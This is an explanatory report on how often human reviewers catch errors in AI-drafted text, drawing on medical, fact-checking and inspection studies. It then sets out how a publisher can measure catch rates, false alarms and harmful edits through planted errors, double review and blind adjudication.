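To bring the error rate down from 10% to 1%, the publisher's reviewers must catch at least nine errors in ten. In most experiments where researchers knew which statements were wrong, people caught fewer than that. The share they caught varied widely with the kind of error, what they could check it against, and whether they had already seen an AI's assessment.

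### Doctors reviewing drafts

Some of the clearest evidence on how often people catch errors comes from medicine, where doctors increasingly edit model-drafted text. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 physicians 18 patient messages with draft replies. Four of the drafts contained a fault. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each fault, so only 25% to 35% caught it.

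Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least four physicians must therefore have edited each faulty draft and still left the fault in. A publisher that counted edited drafts as checked would have missed these remaining faults. The study used simulated messages and only four faults, so other errors could be much easier or harder to catch. The figures also don't include a false alarm rate.

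A later trial involved real patients. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports that researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to have their discharge documents either assembled from templates or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with model-written drafts. Reviewers caught most of one kind of error and few of another:

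| Error in the draft | Number | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the patient's record | 22 | 18 | 82% | 61% to 93% |
| Abbreviation written out wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% | 13% to 48% |

The Wilson intervals, which assume that the errors were independent, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In a medical note, "RA" can mean "room air" or "rheumatoid arthritis", and a model that picks the wrong one still produces a sensible phrase where the reader expects one. An invented extra treatment is easier to notice because nothing in the record corresponds to it.

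Across the two kinds of error, reviewers caught 24 of 44, or 55%. If nine in ten of the errors had been wrong abbreviations, the same reviewers would have caught about 33% overall. The publisher should therefore be careful about applying one catch rate to both its sports reports and its local history.

The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were not simply approving what the model wrote. The errors they missed seem to have done little harm, since none of the discrepancies in the 117 final medical records counted as seriously consequential.

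*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result, but for a single error. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases from scratch. After an hour's break, they edited model-written drafts for the same cases. An audit of the drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. One error is too few to estimate a catch rate. The physicians had also just written their own notes on the same patients, so they knew the cases better than most reviewers would.

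Three other physicians then scored the notes without knowing how each had been produced. The edited notes scored slightly lower for correctness than the unedited drafts (4.38 against 4.45 out of 5). This is weak evidence that editing introduced a few errors, because the scorers agreed poorly on correctness and saw each draft six times. When the researchers used only the first scores for each case, the difference was no longer significant.

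### Raters checking single sentences

Jain and colleagues tested more people on more varied text. Their 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers took the majority label as correct. They then recruited 475 online workers, not selected for fact-checking skill, to judge the sentences using web searches.

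The accuracy figures given earlier, 75.1% for single raters and 80.6% for a majority vote (84.7% in the paper's appendix), combine missed errors and false alarms. Jain and colleagues split their results by whether an AI had judged the sentence correctly, not by whether the sentence was accurate, so their figures can't be used to calculate how often raters caught errors or how often they flagged accurate sentences.

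Suppose the publisher's reviewers also judged 75.1% of claims correctly, and 10% of the claims were wrong. Their false alarm rate would have to be between 17% and 28%, which means wrongly flagging about 3,000 to 5,000 correct claims, but their catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The raters' false alarm rate may be higher than it would be in ordinary editing, because the study treated "unsupported" as inaccurate and scored "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer whether or not the claim was accurate. An editor who can't confirm a claim might look further or ask a colleague.

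Jain and colleagues also built an AI rater that searched the web, and it was right on 87.7% of the sentences. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining answers that agreed with this verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time.

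The researchers therefore let people decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. In a later experiment, the raters also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, and accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%. The number of mislabelled sentences fell from about 236 with the AI alone to 167.

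This is a good result for a combined process, but it doesn't mean people found 91.3% of the errors. The AI judged 1,638 of the 1,918 sentences alone, so no person would have caught the errors it made confidently. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain could be smaller on new text.

### When reviewers see an AI's opinion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement would have been better. It is a particular risk when reviewers see an automated checker's verdicts, because they may stop catching the errors that the checker misses.

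Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups, all of which judged sentences where the AI's confidence was low. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. Unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time. Only the group that saw search results and quotations did significantly better, at 73.3%.

That group improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts reached about 85% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The raters had read several warnings that the AI's output could be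 misleading.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern on a wider set of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some people worked unaided, some saw three candidate answers with short justifications, and some worked through steps where a model had already filled in the answers it was confident about. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

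| Help from the AI | Overall accuracy | On questions the AI got wrong | On questions the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | about 76% → 84% |
| Steps with answers from Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | about 78% → 89% |

The last column is calculated from the other published results. Groups with candidate answers were about as accurate overall as unaided groups, but they corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Of the roughly 1,370 questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups answered about 500 correctly, while groups with candidate answers answered about 280 correctly.

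Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the change. They ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. Jain and colleagues ran their groups at the same time and drew them from one pool, so their similar result makes a real effect more plausible.

The largest drop was on FACTS, a set of factual questions that usually require several web searches. On 240 test questions, unaided groups were right 80.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% for groups with candidate answers and 76.7% for groups with partly completed steps. The two assistants could not search the web, so all the candidate answers could easily be wrong. People may have picked the most plausible one instead of searching.

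One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish musician and 60 years after a certain Danish producer. One of three unaided people found the answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, in just under ten minutes. Three others worked through the model's steps, but each started from a different fact the model had filled in, and they reached three different wrong answers. The model's final answer, which they did not see, was correct.

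FACTS tests whether people can answer questions, which is harder than checking an existing answer. The suite's other factual test is closer to reviewing claims, because people marked proposed answers about different cultures as true or false. The help made little difference to overall accuracy on that test. Unaided groups were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 71.6% and 72.8% in the two aided conditions.

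The publisher's safest option is probably to show reviewers the evidence its checker found but hide the checker's verdict, at least until they have recorded their own. The publisher should also test how well reviewers find errors that the checker misses.

### Time, practice and fluent prose

Jain and colleagues' first group of raters completed about 25 sentences an hour, or one every two and a half minutes. At that pace, checking each of the publisher's 20,000 claims once would take about 800 hours. A reviewer who reviews a 40-claim article in 20 minutes has 30 seconds per claim, which is hardly enough to find and read a source.

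Extra time does not guarantee better checking. When Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy, those raters slowed down, but their accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance. Their accuracy may have improved more on the harder sentences that the AI had got wrong, from about 61% to 67%. Shi and colleagues also found that large increases in the time people took did not consistently improve accuracy.

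Organisations often adopt model-written drafts to save time, and some of that saving may come from lighter checking. In the study by Song and colleagues, the median time to complete a note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds when physicians started from a draft. The saving was less certain in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a trial at Kyoto University Hospital. The 17 eye doctors who completed it wrote discharge summaries for simulated patients, and those who edited drafts were about 59 seconds faster than those who started from scratch. The 95% interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower.

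Practice seems to help raters more than money does. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Some of the increase may reflect which raters chose to return, and raters in the later experiments also worked more slowly on average.

Practice also changed which kinds of help were useful. Showing the experienced raters search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%. A publisher that tested a checking tool on new staff could therefore be wrong about whether it helps experienced editors.

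Expertise in a subject helps people find errors less than one might expect. Biro's participants were physicians reading about medicine, and the specialists in Huang's study judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly in their own fields. Experts seldom know the exact date or percentage in a sentence, and familiarity with the subject may make them less inclined to look it up.

Errors are probably harder to find in well-written text. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which polished but fabricated research summaries readily persuaded emergency doctors to act on false findings. Editors who treat clumsy writing as a sign of careless work lose that cue when a language model writes the draft.

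### Highlighting doubtful passages

If reviewers cannot check everything, software could mark the claims most likely to be wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. People researched products with a language model, and some saw answers with colours showing the model's confidence in particular details. The colours made people substantially more likely to notice wrong information and improved their decisions.

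The benefit depends on what the highlighting misses. Suppose the publisher's reviewers catch 50% of errors unaided. With highlighting, they catch 80% of the errors that the software marks but only 20% of those it leaves unmarked, because they read the unmarked text less carefully. (These rates are invented.) If the software marks 90% of the errors, reviewers catch

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

If it marks only half, they catch 50%, the same as without it. If it marks fewer than half, highlighting makes the review worse.

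The publisher's checker from the previous section also raises false alarms, since 920 of the 2,360 claims it flags are correct. Reviewers who keep finding that highlighted claims are true may start to dismiss the highlights. Others may change correct claims because the software marked them.

Jain and colleagues gave people only the claims on which an AI had low confidence, which is a stricter form of highlighting. This worked because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well and because people did better than the AI on those claims. Earlier results on overconfident models suggest that the publisher can't assume either condition holds for its own checker.

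### Rare errors

People may also miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, which is best known from experiments with pictures. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

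Later experiments mostly confirm the effect, though its size depends on the task. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that it largely disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, which suggests that some of the misses were motor errors. But in further experiments that year, Wolfe and colleagues found that the effect was robust. They found that when targets were rare, people mainly became less willing to report one, which lowers both the false alarm rate and the catch rate.

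The effect also appears among professionals at work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a study that added 50 breast X-rays showing cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same X-rays in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

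There is less evidence from text. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people process 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1%. However, recognising a malicious email is a different task from checking a date. A reviewer who looks up every claim in a reliable source should be less affected by how rare errors are than one who reads until something seems wrong.

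If the effect does carry over to fact-checking, many experiments overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in ordinary work. Four of Biro's 18 drafts were faulty, and most of the hidden claims that Huang's specialists judged were wrong, but only about one in ten of the publisher's claims is wrong. Errors would be even rarer for a second reviewer, because the first would already have removed some. The publisher therefore shouldn't assume that two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors in a test would together catch 91% of the errors in its articles.

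Practice may be a partial remedy. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of it, with many targets and immediate feedback, helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. This may not work as well for editors, but it would be easy to try.

### When review works well

Reviewers do best when they can compare the text with a reliable reference. The transcriptionists who corrected dictated medical notes had the recording, and the clinicians who removed 18 of 22 unsupported statements had the patient's record. The publisher has no such reference at hand for many of its claims, but it could require the model to supply a source and the relevant passage with each one. Reviewers would still have to confirm that the source is genuine and trustworthy.

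Reviewed drafts can also be better than what people write without help. In the study by Song and colleagues, the notes that physicians edited scored 4.38 for correctness, and those they wrote from scratch scored 4.20. The audit found six omissions in the model's drafts, but the physicians' own notes left out the same items 58% of the time. But this advantage comes mainly from the quality of the drafts, since the unedited ones scored at least as well for correctness as the edited ones.

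## Measuring your own reviewers

The catch rates in those experiments ranged from about 25% to 82%, so the publisher can't safely assume that any of them applies to its own reviewers. It has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, how often they flag correct claims, and how often their edits leave a claim wrong.

The labellers who checked 1,000 random draft claims found 80 errors without seeing the reviewers' work. If the reviewers flagged 48 of those 80, their catch rate was 60%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 70%. No test is more realistic than this one, because it uses the model's own errors. But with only 80 errors, splitting them by reviewer or by kind of error would leave only a handful in each group.

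### Planting errors

The publisher can get a larger test by planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. The idea comes from software testing. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces it to H. D. Mills, who proposed in 1972 adding artificial bugs to a program and assuming that testers find the same share of the real ones. If the publisher's reviewers caught 120 of 200 planted errors (60%) and 960 real ones, the drafts would contain about 960 / 0.6 = 1,600 real errors, or 8% of the 20,000 claims, the same as the random sample found.

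Planted errors should resemble the model's real ones. The publisher can sort the 80 errors from its sample by kind, such as wrong dates, misread sources and overstated causes, and plant each kind in the same proportion. Huang's team worked from a similar list, which included misattributed citations, reversed causes and missing qualifiers. Changing the bridge's opening year from 1932 to 1832 would test very little. Replacing it with the year construction began is closer to an error a model might make.

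Each planted error starts as a claim that someone has confirmed. After one person alters it, a second person checks that the new version is false and that a reviewer could discover this. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, took this precaution with 145 errors planted in 55 research papers. Each paper still contained the evidence contradicting its errors, so a reviewer could find them by comparing passages. To test whether reviewers look things up, the publisher should instead alter every mention of the fact. Otherwise a reviewer may catch the error without opening a source, for example by noticing that the article gives two different years.

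The labelled sample includes 920 correct claims from 100 articles, so the publisher can plant two errors in each article without checking new claims first. This requires labelling the articles before review. The altered articles then go into the normal queue with the normal deadlines. Reviewers should know that the publisher sometimes plants errors, but not when or where, and the file's edit history must not reveal the planted errors.

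Someone who does no reviewing keeps a register of the planted errors. For each one, it lists the article, the original and altered wording, the kind of error, the source that proves it false, and what the reviewer did. Before release, a program restores the original wording, even where a reviewer has already corrected the error, because retyping the sentences by hand could introduce new errors. The program also blocks any article that still has an open entry. Someone also has to search the headline, summary and captions, in case an editor has copied a planted error into them. Where a leftover error could hurt someone, as with a drug dose, it is safer to plant errors only in copies that the publisher will never release.

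If the reviewers catch 120 of the 200 planted errors, the team's catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 53% to 67%. If ten reviewers each saw 20 of those errors, the interval for a reviewer who caught 12 would be wider, from 39% to 78%.

Airport security has much more experience with this kind of test. Many airports add stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of real bags, usually 1% to 4% of them, and record whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years. It took about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which by their formula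 takes about 170 images. The publisher therefore shouldn't discipline a reviewer based on only 20 planted errors.

### How planted errors mislead

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, which would make the catch rate look too high. Briand and colleagues cite this objection from software engineers, who found it hard to write artificial bugs that resembled natural ones. The publisher can compare the catch rate on its 200 planted errors with the rate on the 80 real ones, although a sample of 80 would reveal only a large difference.

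Airports can make a similar comparison because they also run covert tests, in which people carry real prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues found that screeners who did better on planted images also did better in almost 1,200 of these tests. Planted images can therefore help identify the better screeners, but this result does not show that screeners catch real and planted items equally often.

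Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and about a third of the images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items added to loose objects in a tray and 8% for items added to bags. In an article, a change of style or a mistake that no model would make could reveal that an error was planted. The publisher could test for this by showing an editor a mixture of planted and real errors and asking which are which. If the editor can tell them apart much better than chance, the planted errors need to be more realistic.

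Airport systems tell screeners immediately whether a suspicious item was planted. This helps with training and motivation, but it also teaches screeners what planted items look like. The publisher could wait until the end of a batch to reveal which claims were planted, as Huang's team did before asking its specialists to confirm the hidden claims. Reviewers can then also object if a "false" claim is true.

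Planting also makes errors more common, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when there are more of them. Planting 200 errors would raise the error rate of the publisher's drafts only from 8% to 9%, but it would double an error rate of 1%. If its text were that clean, the publisher would do better to spread the planted errors over several months.

### Comparing two reviewers

You can also estimate the catch rate by having two people review the same articles without seeing each other's work. Suppose reviewer A finds 60 real errors, reviewer B finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. B found 40 of A's 60 errors, or two thirds. If B also found two thirds of all the errors, then B's 50 are two thirds of the total, so the total is 75. Together the reviewers found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different errors, so about five remain.

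Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived this estimate in a single page. Let *N* be the unknown number of errors, and *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> the two catch rates. On average, A finds *N* × *s*<sub>A</sub> errors and B finds *N* × *s*<sub>B</sub>. If A's chance of finding an error does not depend on whether B finds it, both find *N* × *s*<sub>A</sub> × *s*<sub>B</sub>. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves *N*:

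estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The number that both reviewers missed is then

(found only by A × found only by B) / found by both = 20 × 10 / 40 = 5

The same counts give catch rates of 60/75 = 80% for A, 50/75 = 67% for B and 70/75 = 93% for the two together.

Biologists call the method capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. According to Bogomolny's *Proofreading Example*, William Feller had described the calculation in his probability textbook before Polya's paper, and had credited Ernest Rutherford with using it to count flashes of light. A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, points out that planting errors is mathematically the same method, with the planted errors taking the place of the first reviewer's findings.

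Before using the formula, an adjudicator has to remove false alarms from both lists and decide which entries describe the same error. Suppose each list also contained 15 false alarms, one of which appeared on both. The lists would then have 75 and 65 entries, with 41 in common, and the estimated total would rise from 75 to 119.

Small counts also make the estimate unstable. In the Air Force report's example, two people find 20 and 25 bugs. The estimated total is 125 if they share four bugs, 100 if they share five and 83 if they share six. A common adjustment for small samples adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives 74.9 for the publisher, and it still produces an estimate when the reviewers share no errors. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated two-person inspections under 48 sets of conditions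 and recommended this version.

### Errors that both reviewers miss

Polya called independence "an essential assumption", but it often fails because some errors are harder for everyone to find. Suppose the articles contain the 75 errors above and another 25 that neither reviewer would notice, perhaps because the only evidence is in a paper archive. A still finds 60 errors and B finds 50, including 40 that both find, so the formula still gives 75. But the true total is 100, so A's catch rate is 60% instead of 80%, and 30 errors remain instead of five.

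The problem is smaller when the hard errors are merely less likely to be found. If each of two reviewers catches 90% of 50 easy errors and 30% of 50 hard ones, each finds 60 on average, and 45 of those are found by both. The formula then estimates 80 errors in total, when there are 100. If the publisher can sort the errors into easy and hard and apply the formula to each group, it gets the correct answer of 50 for both, but sorting doesn't help with errors that neither reviewer can find.

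The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on dates and B on quotations, for example, their lists will overlap less than they would by chance. The Air Force report describes two such people as "fishing in different waters". If the reviewers discuss the articles with each other, their lists will overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low.

Software researchers have tested the method on documents with known errors, and the estimates were usually too low. Briand and colleagues used eight versions of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 errors that had originally arisen during development. NASA software professionals had inspected each version separately, and the researchers tested the method on every possible pair of inspectors. With two inspectors, the standard estimate was typically about 45% too low. If the publisher's estimate of 75 were that far off, the true total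 would be about 136 and A's catch rate would be 44%.

None of the six estimators tested was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the recommended estimator allows some errors to be harder to find than others. Scaling up small teams' estimates by the average shortfall on other documents made some estimates too high and left others too low.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text, a task closer to the publisher's. Their estimates were also too low. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested the method on naturally occurring errors in student project documents. Its estimates were too low after one inspection but too high after a second.

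A biased estimate can still help the publisher decide whether to check a batch again. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of inspectors who find 20 of 30 errors when the target is 57%. An estimate of 24 errors makes their catch rate look like 83% instead of 67%, but the document passes either way. The bias could lead to the wrong decision if the publisher required two reviewers to catch 90% of errors. Its batch would pass with an apparent catch rate of 93%, even if 25 hidden errors made the real rate 70%.

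### Measuring false alarms and bad edits

The false alarm rate depends on what reviewers do with correct claims, so planted errors and double review don't measure it. To measure it, the publisher first needs a record of every flag. The correction log isn't enough, because it won't show a false alarm when a reviewer doubts a correct date, looks it up and leaves it alone.

Suppose reviewers flag 1,880 of the 20,000 claims. The log listed only 1,200 changed claims, so at least 680 flags left no trace there. The publisher draws 200 flagged and 200 unflagged claims at random and shuffles them together. An adjudicator then judges the original wording of each without knowing which ones the reviewers flagged:

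| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the drafts | 1,880 | 18,120 |
| Claims adjudicated | 200 | 200 |
| Adjudicator finds them wrong | 102 | 7 |
| Adjudicator finds them correct | 98 | 193 |

Scaling the counts up to the full drafts gives about 920 correct claims that reviewers flagged and about 17,490 that they passed, a false alarm rate of 5.0%. Ignoring clustering, the interval is about 4.3% to 5.7%.

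The table also gives a catch rate of 60%, but that figure depends on only seven missed errors, and its interval runs from roughly 43% to 76%. The unflagged claims are still worth including because an adjudicator who sees only flagged claims knows that a colleague doubted every one of them, and may agree too readily.

The adjudicator later judges the released wording of the flagged claims, again mixed with others. If 20 of the 98 false alarms ended with a wrong claim, the rate of harmful changes, *d*, is about 20% (interval 14% to 29%). If 10 of the 102 caught errors are still wrong, the rate of failed corrections, *w*, is about 10% (interval 5% to 17%). Planted errors give a second estimate of *w*, because the register contains the right answer for each of the 120 that reviewers caught. For this estimate, the publisher has to save the reviewers' wording before restoring the original.

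### Planting false flags

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to review translations in which someone had already marked the errors. The translators could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones. For one document in each of two language pairs, the researchers also planted false marks. They picked one or two words at random where none of three earlier annotators had seen an error, and labelled them as major errors.

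| What translators did with false marks | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed them | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Kept them | 12.8% | 24.8% |

The researchers had expected translators to keep almost none of the false marks. A few translators account for much of the result, including one who kept 78.8%. The median translator kept 8.8% in one language pair and 13.5% in the other. The false marks were also random, so they were probably easier to reject than a colleague's plausible doubt about a date.

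The rest of the study suggests that a second look catches more missed errors than false alarms. Translators who rechecked their own marks deleted about 10% of them but added new marks equal to 30% of the original number in one language pair and 41% in the other. The study had no answer key, so some of the new marks may have been false alarms.

The publisher can use this method if one person flags claims and another edits them. It could flag as doubtful 100 claims that it knows are correct, pass them to the editor with the real flags, and count how many the editor makes wrong. This measures *d* directly. The false flags need the same register and clean-up as planted errors.

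### Which method to use

The hours below are rough estimates based on the earlier times for labelling and reviewing claims, plus 15 minutes to write, check and remove each planted error.

| Method | Rates it gives | Extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 planted errors in labelled articles | Catch rate, failed corrections | About 50 hours | Planted errors may be too easy |
| Double review of 30 articles | Catch rate of each reviewer, errors remaining | About 50 hours for the second reviewer and 50 for an adjudicator | Overstates the catch rate when both miss the same errors |
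| Blind adjudication of 400 claims from 100 articles | False alarm rate, harmful changes, failed corrections, rough catch rate | About 140 hours | Depends on the adjudicator's accuracy |
| 100 planted false flags | Harmful changes | About 10 hours | Covers only flags passed to an editor |

The publisher can estimate all four rates by using planted errors and blind adjudication together. Double review makes more sense where two people already read every article, since the second reading adds no work. The catch rate it gives is best treated as an upper limit, unless the two reviewers look for different things.

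Whichever method it uses, the publisher should calculate the rates separately for each kind of error, because an overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors, as it did with the discharge summaries. Alharbi used two older language models as reviewers, and together they caught 12.1% of the planted errors. One model, Pixtral Large, caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, but neither caught any statement that reversed the direction of a trend. A test made up mostly of invalid statistical claims would have made Pixtral look like a good reviewer.

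The publisher's 60% could be the average of a similar split. Suppose 100 of its 200 planted errors were wrong names and dates, and reviewers caught 80 of them. The other 100 were misinterpreted sources, and reviewers caught 40. The intervals would run from 71% to 87% for names and dates and from 31% to 50% for misinterpretations, so even a test this small would show where reviewers need help.

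## Calculating what review leaves behind

The publisher can use these rates to calculate how many errors to expect in the released text after review. Suppose it first tells reviewers to flag a claim only when they think it is wrong, not just because they want to look it up. They now flag about half as many correct claims, but change a larger share of the ones they flag. New measurements give a pre-review error rate *e* of 8%, a catch rate *s* of 60% and a false alarm rate *f* of 2.6%. Reviewers make a harmful change in 50% of false alarms (*d*) and give 5% of caught errors a wrong replacement (*w*).

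The errors left after review are misses, failed corrections and harmful changes. No claim belongs to more than one of these groups, so their shares add up:

post-review error rate = *e*(1 − *s*) + *e* × *s* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *d*

| | Calculation | Share of claims | Out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 8% × 40% | 3.2% | 640 |
| Failed corrections | 8% × 60% × 5% | 0.24% | 48 |
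| Harmful changes | 92% × 2.6% × 50% | 1.2% | 239 |
| Total | | 4.6% | 927 |

The released text is about 95.4% accurate, well below the publisher's stated 99%. A simpler formula in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) counts only the errors that reviewers miss. It would give 96.8% and leave out 287 errors that the reviewers introduced.

Catching every error would not be enough either. If *s* were 100%, 80 failed corrections and 239 harmful changes would remain, for an error rate of 1.6%. To reach 99% accuracy, reviewers have to catch more errors and spoil fewer correct claims. Even if they spoiled only a tenth as many, they would still need to catch about 94% of errors.

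The rates from before the new instruction (*f* = 5%, *d* = 20%, *w* = 10%) also give 4.6%, but with twice as many failed corrections and fewer harmful changes. From the total alone, the publisher could not tell whether to work on failed corrections or harmful changes.

The formula assumes that reviewers do not add or delete claims, or change claims they have not flagged. An editor who shortens "opened in about 1932" to "opened in 1932" may create an error without doubting the claim, and the formula would not count that error.

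The calculation also assumes that the rates apply to the text being reviewed. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the same calculation for language models that revise answers. The result is exact for the answers used to measure the rates, but only a prediction for others. In one test on arithmetic problems, predictions of accuracy after revision were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the mix of simple and complex problems stayed the same. When the new problems all had the same complexity, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level of complexity reduced it to 3.8.

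The publisher's reviewers caught 80% of wrong names and dates but only 40% of misinterpreted sources. If misinterpretations grew from half of the errors to three quarters, the overall catch rate would fall to 50% and the error rate after review would rise to 5.4%, even though the reviewers still caught each type of error at the same rate.

### Inspection in factories

Quality engineers worked out much of this reasoning decades ago. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974) calls rejecting a good item a type I error and accepting a bad one a type II error, and calculates how both affect the goods that leave the factory. The usual measure is average outgoing quality, where lower is better. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, define it as the number of defective items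 that leave inspection divided by the number accepted.

Dividing by the accepted items matters when reviewers delete claims. If the publisher's reviewers deleted everything they flagged, the post-review error rate would be

*e*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *e* × *s* − (1 − *e*) × *f*)

or 640 wrong claims out of 18,562, which is 3.4%. That looks better than 4.6%, but the articles would have lost 1,438 claims, 478 of them true. Claims that reviewers add need a check of their own, because none of the measured rates apply to them.

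In Khan and Duffuaa's calculations, rejecting good items lowers the share of defective goods that leave the factory because it leads to more thorough inspection, though it also wastes time and parts. In editing, however, false alarms can add errors, because an editor who doubts a true claim may replace it with a false one.

Factory inspectors can therefore be stricter without making the product worse. Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports that 82 inspectors of parts for American nuclear weapons rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the acceptable ones. With those rates and the same *w* and *d*, the publisher's reviewers would raise the error rate from 8% to 17.6%. They would improve the text only if they spoiled fewer than about one in five of the correct claims they flagged.

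### Stricter and more lenient reviewers

At the publisher's current rates, one in three flags is on a correct claim. Reviewers who flag claims on weaker suspicion will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* describes a similar trade-off with time, in which inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much.

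They name signal detection theory as one of the two theories that researchers use most to study inspection. It separates how well people can tell good items from bad ones from how suspicious they have to be before they object. The table uses the standard form of the theory to show what would happen if the publisher's reviewers kept the same ability but became more lenient or stricter, with *w* and *d* unchanged:

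| Setting | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Left from 20% wrong | Left from 8% wrong | Left from 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 35% | 0.5% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Current | 60% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Strict | 82% | 10% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 5.2% |

How strict review should be depends on how many errors the drafts contain. Strict review works best when 20% of the claims are wrong, but when only 8% are wrong, its harmful changes alone amount to 4.6% of all claims. The current level of strictness is close to the best possible for drafts with 8% of claims wrong, so asking these reviewers to be more or less suspicious would not help. To leave fewer errors, they would have to get better at distinguishing true claims from false ones, or do less harm when they are mistaken.

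Strict review would be much safer if fewer false alarms led to harmful changes. If only 10% did, the strict setting would leave 2.7% of claims wrong and the current setting would leave 3.7%.

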